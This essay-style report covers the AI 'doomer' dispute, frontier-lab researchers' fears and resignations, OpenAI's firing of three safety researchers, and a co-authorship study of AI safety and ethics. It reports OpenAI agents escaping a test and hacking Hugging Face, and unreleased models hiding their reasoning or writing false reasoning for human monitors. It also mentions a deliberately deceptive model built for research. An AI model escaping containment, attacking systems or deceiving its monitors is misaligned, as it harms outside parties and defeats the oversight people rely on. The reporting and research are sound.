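Sun calls "doomer" "an extremely effective insult" in Washington. She says that Andreessen, Sacks and others on the tech right have linked AI safety to "woke" politics and earlier attempts to regulate online speech. So a Republican who might worry about losing control of AI hears that this is the other side's concern.

Sacks did not always dismiss the risks. In May 2025 he called superintelligence beyond human control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was exaggerating them and had an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would keep out competitors.

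The dispute became much more heated in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", and that Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump then called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) adds that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". By this stage "doomer" had two largely incompatible meanings, a helpless pessimist and a member of a well-organised conspiracy.

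The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write AI safety rules carefully, perhaps with exemptions for small developers. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter article, warns that the rules Anthropic wants would cost small companies more than they could afford. That could be true even if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes. Andreessen himself acknowledges that sincere reformers can be right while companies exploit them.

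The critics have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread the attacks on people who warn about AI, though he grants that the groups spreading those warnings are also well funded. Sacks, one of the critics, co-founded an investment firm, so each side can accuse the other of having financial motives.

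### Three documents compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how texts from three camps describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* to represent people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto to represent accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent critics of the harm AI does now.

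| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main threat | Superintelligent AI with goals of its own that wipes out humanity | Stagnation, and the rules and pessimism that cause it | AI that deepens inequality and serves those already in power |
| Remedy | A global "off switch" and international limits on development | Free markets and faster building | Research led by the communities it affects, and refusal to build harmful systems |
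| Good society | Humanity survives, and only then benefits from AI | Abundant energy and intelligence, and expansion into space | Power and resources shared with marginalised people |

Each camp's remedy looks dangerous to at least one of the others. The off switch MIRI proposes would need the kind of central control that Andreessen counts among his enemies, while the acceleration he wants would bring the catastrophe MIRI fears closer. DAIR would object to leaving the decision either to governments and technical experts or to entrepreneurs. Agreeing on a probability of extinction would therefore not end the dispute, because the three also disagree about who should be in charge.

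Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as settled unless people adopt the proposed remedy. However, they set out to study how these groups make AI's future seem inevitable, and they chose manifestos, which rarely dwell on doubt. One text also can't represent a whole community. Several of the safety experts McLean interviewed, for example, were much less certain of disaster than MIRI is.

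### What builders and doomers share

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that both sides believe AI is vastly powerful and will decide the fate of civilisation, while a separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both views as hype. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", a phrase that could easily appear in a warning from MIRI. He is less consistent about risk. In margin notes on his June essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objects that Andreessen treats AI as an ordinary computer program whenever he discusses its dangers and as infinitely wise and compassionate whenever he discusses its benefits.

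The two sides also share some intellectual influences. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace current fears of superintelligence partly to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea that AI would inevitably surpass people. Andreessen names Kurzweil as another patron saint and borrows his claim that technological progress speeds itself up. Yudkowsky also set out to build advanced AI before he came to fear it. Torres and Gebru group effective altruism, rationalism and several older futurist movements under the name "TESCREAL", as Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)*. This shared history helps explain why builders and doomers find each other's scenarios easy to imagine. But people who share it can still disagree sincerely. Beff Jezos and bayeslord defined their movement partly against effective altruists who opposed AGI.

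In practice the positions can be close. Sacks accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fear-mongering, but Amodei wrote in December 2026 that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of China. He still wanted to slow down enough to develop it safely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). Sacks told CBS News that the risks were manageable and that he wanted to "proceed safely". They disagree about what pace is safe and whether government should enforce it, and the labels "builder" and "doomer" don't describe that disagreement very well.

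Builders also accuse the safety side of punishing dissent. Andreessen compares that side to millenarian sects that await the end of the world, though the Palladium essay rejects the comparison because such sects expected a permanent utopia. The people in Berkeley who hid their doubts from friends are better evidence for the charge. Sun adds that an executive who cares little about safety may pretend to care, because many of the best researchers won't work for one who doesn't. Builders can be intolerant too. Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel criticised the manifesto, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

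Social pressure therefore depends on the audience. The same executive might have good reason to sound worried when recruiting researchers and confident when meeting investors, so neither tone would be strong evidence of what the executive believes.

### Careers and policy

Nobody has measured whether the word "doomer" changes what people do. Sun believes, based on conversations, that it steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Her most striking example is a friend at Berkeley who said that about half of her doctoral cohort was leaving early for AI labs. Sun attributes that mainly to money and the fear of having no stake in an automated economy, so the example isn't evidence that the word influenced them.

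Other cases point the opposite way. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. He is one person, but applications to MATS have surged, so the "doomer" label has clearly not stopped the field from growing. It could still have discouraged people who never applied, particularly those who hoped to found a company or raise money from investors. To find out, researchers would have to follow students from before they chose a career and ask them privately what they feared about each option.

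The evidence on policy is also indirect. Andreessen had access to politicians. Axios reported that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, listened to him and had invited him to a forum on AI the week after the manifesto appeared. Trump's talk of a hoax came days after Sacks and his co-hosts had called the alarm a psyop, which suggests that the language spread. But Basu describes Trump as an accelerationist "from the start", so Trump may have adopted a convenient phrase for a policy he already favoured. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't tell how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. The insult had not kept AI regulation off the agenda by December 2026, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, lawmakers in Washington and many states were still drafting rules.

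## People at frontier labs who fear what they build

Some of the people most worried about AGI are helping to build it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

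That figure was Hubinger's personal judgement, not Anthropic's, and he later said the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon left the industry over this danger while Hubinger stayed to work on it, so fear of AGI evidently doesn't determine whether someone will work for a company trying to build it.

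### Why Coxon left

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

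He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to reach AGI first.

It is hard to say which of the usual explanations fits Coxon. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined a circle of rationalists in London after university. He knew the arguments before he entered a lab, which points to selection. But he spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher", and a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous failed to talk him out of it.

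At that time Coxon assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary. Then, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's report on the incident shocked Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and he resigned days after it came out. Academics could read the same report, but his years in the labs may have made it more alarming to him.

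By November he was less sure about leaving. He told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

### Four reasons for staying

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies San Francisco's AI culture, has asked many of the people who stay why they do. She told 80,000 Hours that she spoke with researchers from frontier labs, some friends and some strangers, off the record for about an hour each. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, most said they had no idea. Nearly everyone she knows in the industry expects AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and she says a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers.

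Sun heard four main reasons, but her account can't show how common each one is, because she did not say how many people she interviewed and she found some of them through her own social circle. A useful way to test each reason is to ask what would happen if every lab acted on it, because some work for one company only as long as its rivals don't use them.

**The benefits are worth the risk.** This was probably the most common answer. Researchers hoped that AGI would cure all diseases, make goods and housing very cheap and free people from work they dislike. The argument doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it would still hold if every lab adopted it. But it supports building AGI eventually more than building it as fast as possible. As with Andreessen's point about deaths from delay, the case for speed depends on how much danger a slower pace would remove, and someone who accepts Hubinger's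 estimate should think it would remove a lot. Researchers can also accept a 10% risk for themselves, but nearly everyone else who would bear it has had no say.

Sun found a widespread belief among the researchers that the path of technology is fixed. They told her that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on.

That may be true, but it becomes a problem when every lab says it. Suppose five labs are in a race that carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one stops, the other four continue and the chance stays at about 10%, or rises to 11% if the most careful lab is the one that stops. If all five slowed down together, the chance would fall to 4%. Each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but as long as they all act on this, the risk stays at 10%. The argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement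 to slow down together. A lab that sincerely believed the argument should want such an agreement.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Coxon similarly argued that joining the race should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He thought incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made an agreement between American labs more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, saying that this might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

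The heads of the labs have since moved towards this view. Amodei wrote in September that companies must slow AI improvement without halting training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits, and chief executive Sam Altman endorsed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). That makes it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to cite the other's recklessness as a reason to hurry.

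The argument is even weaker when individual researchers apply it to themselves. Sun says labs have offered pay packages of $100 million because so few people can do this work. If that is right, the most sought-after researchers are the hardest to replace, so they have the least reason to think their leaving would change nothing.

**AI development is safer with careful people inside the labs.** Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. They argued that theory was not enough and that safety researchers needed advanced models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Hubinger building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude in 2023 to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. That experiment required access to a capable model, but not necessarily a job at a company competing to build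 the next one.

A careful new lab also adds a competitor to the race. Suppose that whichever existing lab wins has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new lab would have only an 8% chance if it won, but the added competition makes every lab hurry, which raises each one's risk by two percentage points. If the new lab has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk rises from 12% to 12.8%. It would need a better than even chance of winning to make the world safer. These figures are invented. Five of the safety experts McLean interviewed thought the existence of the leading labs was probably bad for the world, and added competition is one way they could be right.

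If every lab believes it is the most careful, only one can be right. The argument is stronger when applied to a type of work. The danger would probably fall if every lab hired more people to find out how its models misbehave, unless companies used the findings mainly to release models sooner. There is no reason to expect the same result from hiring more people to make models more capable. The argument therefore supports Hubinger's job much better than the one Coxon left.

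Some researchers join frontier labs because they expect AGI to make most labour worthless and want to own shares in the companies that replace it. Sun has heard enough young workers give this reason in private to take it seriously, although she thinks their talk of a "permanent underclass" is partly a joke. Shares could make up for a lost salary, but they would be no use after human extinction. The reason can make sense for one person, but most people cannot get a job at OpenAI, and each talented person who takes one for this reason helps bring about the economy they fear.

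Sun also met a few influential people who cared little whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that AI take over. She does not think this view is common in the labs. The question of how to justify the risk hardly arises for people who hold it.

### Hiring, shares and colleagues

A lab's interviews, its shares and its social life can each make a researcher sound more worried than they would elsewhere, or less.

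Anthropic selects partly for concern about safety. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that every candidate has a "culture interview". One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous workplace forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Such questions favour people who put safety first, but also people who can guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons.

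Worried people also move between labs. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Each move raises the share of worried staff at Anthropic and lowers it at OpenAI without anyone changing their mind. These moves could explain some of the difference Coxon saw between the two labs.

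Employees who own shares have a reason to avoid statements that would lower the company's value. Whether warnings of extinction do that is disputed, so it's unclear whether owning shares discourages such warnings or encourages them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. He called them "blood money" at Stanford and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After a few days of ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had criticised OpenAI while he still stood to gain from its success, which is evidence that he was sincere if the criticism could have lowered the share price.

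Colleagues' approval may affect some opinions more than others. It seems fairly safe for Anthropic employees to say that AI could kill everyone, since Hubinger did so under his own name and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. It may be harder to say that the company should not be in the race. Coxon told Mills that he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An employee there could share all of their colleagues' fears about the technology and still never hear a serious argument against building it.

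Coxon wrote that many executives and experienced researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but express their fears in private. If he is right, public statements from the labs understate how worried these people are, much as fear of ridicule may lead academics to hide their worry.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, which raised the question of how far staff can take their disagreement. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable, because people can use it to catch a misbehaving model. Balesni had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

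On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns. They did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman said that using the messaging app was not the only reason for the decision.

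The researchers say they leaked nothing and never received a written explanation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking to the press.

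Some of the public record fits OpenAI's account. While they still worked there, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. Mowshowitz quotes both in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company had evidently tolerated alarming posts for a while. But Korbak and Balesni had been working on an outside investigation and an industry-wide limit on model design, which would burden a company much more than a post, so OpenAI could have tolerated the posts and still wanted to stop the work. Without knowing what the alleged breach was, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

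Under either account, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking, because they don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. If so, silence from OpenAI's remaining staff is weak evidence of what they think. The researchers also feared that the company would use the case as an excuse to shut out independent auditors. That has not happened so far. OpenAI later announced that METR and Redwood Research had tested its safety systems in a pilot, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings.

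OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### Doubts about models that nobody outside has seen

Staff who fear speaking openly may still talk to a reporter anonymously. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors.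 Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face hack supports the point about internal models, since one of the models behind it had not been released.

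Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, especially since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The July 2026 letter in which employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development is a better guide to numbers. Wang, who signed it with 1,385 others, guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred to stay out of it, so the share who privately want a slower pace could be much higher.

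The sources were reacting to tests that outsiders have not seen, so different evidence could plausibly explain their alarm. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among the lab staff he knew began to change in June because of what they saw in internal tests. If the same people changed their minds, selection can't explain the change. But this is one person's impression of his acquaintances, who presumably also talk to one another.

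### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that warnings about extinction are a way to make AI look powerful. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who make technology nobody else can understand, and that its warnings draw on this myth. He complains that journalists barely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed the people who make the technology know best. The linguist Emily Bender told him that people in the industry are readily believed whether they promise salvation or doom, while critics end up in a "sceptics box".

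Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says the warnings may be hype to attract investment. Her main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing.

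The newsletter Big Technology argues that if the warnings are marketing, they are failing badly. They lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the labs need rapid growth to justify their valuations. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, which would be odd if they were good for sales. The newsletter adds that people who speak out can benefit through podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, though this doesn't make their warnings wrong.

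Share prices offer some evidence for both sides. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September alarm, and Anthropic's shares dropped below their offer price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report. But Anthropic had just completed the largest share offering in history, at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, ten weeks after one of its leaders said AI might kill everyone. Investors were clearly not deterred, although they may have ignored the warnings and bought the shares for the company's growth.

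More direct evidence would come from cases where a marketer and a sincerely frightened person would behave differently.

| What to look at | If the warnings are marketing | If the fear is sincere | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private conversations | Staff sound less alarmed than in public | Staff sound at least as alarmed | Sun's interviews and Coxon's account suggest they are at least as alarmed |
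| People with no stake in the company | They drop the subject | They keep warning | Coxon kept warning after he gave up his Anthropic shares |
| Timing | Warnings peak before share sales and product launches | Warnings follow incidents and test results | Coxon's came days after METR's report, but also ten weeks before Anthropic's share sale |
| Binding limits | Executives resist limits that would cost their company money | Executives accept them, provided rivals must too | Altman was still only hoping for common limits in late November |

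Private conversations are the strongest evidence that these fears are sincere, because people aren't marketing a product when they speak privately. This evidence is better for researchers than for executives. The executives' sincerity will be easier to judge when someone offers them a binding limit.

None of this answers Ball and Bender's complaint about expertise. A pretraining researcher knows how models learn and how they behave in tests. But an estimate of the risk of human extinction also depends on how governments, companies and the public would respond, and a lab employee has no special authority on these subjects. Lennard's claim about distraction could also be true even if the warnings are sincere. Researchers could test it by checking whether coverage of surveillance, data centres and lost jobs falls when warnings of extinction increase. Her own examples suggest that opposition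 to these harms was growing by September 2026, after more than three years of such warnings.

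## Why AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together

Builders expect AGI to go well and doomers fear it won't, but both treat it as the most important question about AI. Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms AI causes now, such as bias and surveillance, reject that starting point. They doubt that "AGI" means anything definite enough to hope for or fear, and they think the argument over it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, even though both want companies to show more restraint.

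### A vague goal with values inside it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. A company that wants to automate paid work and a scientist who wants to understand intelligence can both say they are working towards AGI. Researchers hide this difference in values when they present AGI as a purely technical target. For example, OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, but no experiment could show that such work matters more than caring for a relative without pay.

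The paper also describes a "generality debt". A team that promises a tool for every purpose can put off deciding whom it is for and how reliable it has to be, much as programmers who rush their code leave repairs for later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They accept that fairness and privacy are contested too, and don't object to that as long as people argue about them openly.

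Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in the abstract of their 2024 paper that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what scans it will receive and what counts as a mistake. They don't know either of these things for a system that is supposed to do any task.

Safety researchers partly work around this problem by testing general models for particular dangers, such as deceiving the people who monitor them. Few would say these tests cover everything. MIRI thinks superintelligence would be so hard to control that companies should stop trying to build it. So the ethics critics and the most pessimistic safety researchers oppose the same projects for different reasons.

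In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk to test how well academics support their claims about it. They found that most left AGI poorly defined, and hardly any discussed the chips, money and political conditions that such a system would need, or who would own it. Many gave probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses seem objective.

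Some of those papers do sound weak. One, for instance, divided short-term from long-term effects at the moment when machines become self-conscious, whereas the usual argument about losing control requires only an AI that pursues the wrong goals very capably. But the review covered only papers found in two academic databases in September 2024, and much of the safety community's work appears on forums or as preprints. Losing control of AI has also become less speculative since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, where two of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. The hack was far less serious than extinction, but people could recognise it as a failure of control without a definition of AGI.

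### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

According to the distraction argument, concern about extinction draws limited talent, money and public attention away from present harms. A lawmaker who spends time on extinction, for example, has less time for software that wrongly denies people benefits. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), describe the result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks.

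The dispute also affects what "safety" means in law. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with a Californian bill that was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring program that unfairly rejected women could satisfy the bill and still fail the blueprint. At the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris suggested that explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were "existential" for the woman they threatened.

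The argument that concern about extinction takes resources away from present harms is strongest for researchers' time. The language technology academics who followed students and funding into mechanistic interpretability had less time for other work. The effect on money is less clear, because effective altruists might otherwise have donated to global health rather than to research on bias. Concern about extinction doesn't seem to make researchers worry less about present harms. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, false information ranked as the top concern even though about half the researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance.

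Safety researchers usually reply that the stakes justify the attention. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. But the 5% is a rough guess. If the true chance were one in a million, the same calculation would give 8,000 deaths, and many present harms would deserve priority. The distraction argument therefore depends on extinction being very unlikely, which has to be shown separately.

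Safety researchers also complain that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" when an engineer may not know what to change in a model to provide it. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is unfair to much of the field, which has produced many exact measures of fairness, but those measures conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A bank with perfect predictions would lend to exactly those people, and would break a rule that both groups must have the same approval rate. Engineers could implement either policy, but somebody has to decide which is fair.

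### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

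Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed if it had some of each. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They labeled authors the same way, using the keywords in all of each author's papers. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with just one paper in the collection.

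Homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group, was 83.1%. The network included 1,233 authors with only safety keywords and 1,003 with only ethics keywords. If these 2,236 people ignored the divide and chose co-authors at random, about 30% of links would join two safety authors (0.55 × 0.55) and about 20% would join two ethics authors (0.45 × 0.45), so homophily would be about 50%.

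The overall rate is higher than either community's rate (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) because a link between the communities lowers both of their rates but counts only once in the total. The three published rates fit the following split of every 100 links.

| | Links within the group | Links across the divide | Homophily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 47 | 17 | about 73% |
| Ethics | 36 | 17 | about 68% |
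| Everyone | 83 | 17 | 83% |

The other 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these mixed authors, but the calculation must have included them. Coauthors all receive their paper's keywords, so an author with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with an author who has only ethics keywords. Every link across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author. The arithmetic suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side.

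That hardly changes the 50% benchmark, because about 55% of link endpoints are on the safety side, but it does change what the 83.1% means. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, yet most authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both.

### What the method may have created

Some of the homophily comes from the way authors are labelled. Two people who have written all their papers together always receive the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, and homophily was far lower. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing papers, so the check can't show how much of the result this similarity explains. They could measure this by comparing each pair of co-authors using only the papers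 they wrote without each other.

Classifying researchers by keyword can also separate people who study the same problem. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint lists "explainability" under safety and "transparency" under ethics, so two teams trying to explain why a bank's model refused a loan could be assigned to different fields because they preferred different words. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a safety researcher who mentions transparency once is counted as a mixed author.

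Even if every label were correct, it would be unclear how unusual 83.1% homophily is. Researchers tend to write with people who share their specialism, and the study has no comparable figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as machine translation and speech recognition. If homophily in those pairs were also about 80%, the split between safety and ethics would look like ordinary specialisation.

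The study's other well-known finding is that a few people connect the two fields. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of authors on opposite sides. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. Well-connected people link most parts of any such network. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students of 200 papers, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations did the same within AI safety.

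The share of researcher pairs connected by five or fewer links is a better sign of separation. It was 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But it was only 15% within ethics, compared with 23.6% within safety, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short connection to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics community seems to be loosely connected internally, as well as separated from safety.

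These findings don't measure what researchers believe. The safety keywords include technical terms such as "out-of-distribution", which refers to data unlike the examples a model learned from, so an engineer who makes image recognition more reliable in fog could count as a safety author without having thought about extinction. The study also left out forums where many people in the Berkeley community publish. Co-authors can also share a method, a grant or a supervisor and still disagree about AGI.

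Roytburg and Miller suggest that the arguments over distraction and scope underlie the separation, but also conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Disagreement may keep people from working together, but it may also result partly from their never having done so. To find out, researchers would have to ask people for their views before and after they first worked with someone from the other community.

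### One family of ideologies

Gebru and Torres offer a different reason for ethics researchers to avoid working with safety researchers. They argue that people who want to build AGI and people who fear it share a family of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits), extropianism (an early, very optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that superintelligence will transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

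Torres compares the dispute between builders and doomers to a family quarrel, telling Religion News Service that such quarrels can be vicious but that relatives "share most everything else". According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, so he seems not to have minded the label.

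Gebru and Torres's most serious charge, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, sexism and other attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people building AGI. They argue that this results in technology that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

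This history does not refute the ideas it traces or show that ideology causes the harms. Wang points out that automated decisions were hurting marginalised people long before generative AI became common. Companies and governments can produce biased software by using biased records and checking the results badly, even if they don't want to build AGI.

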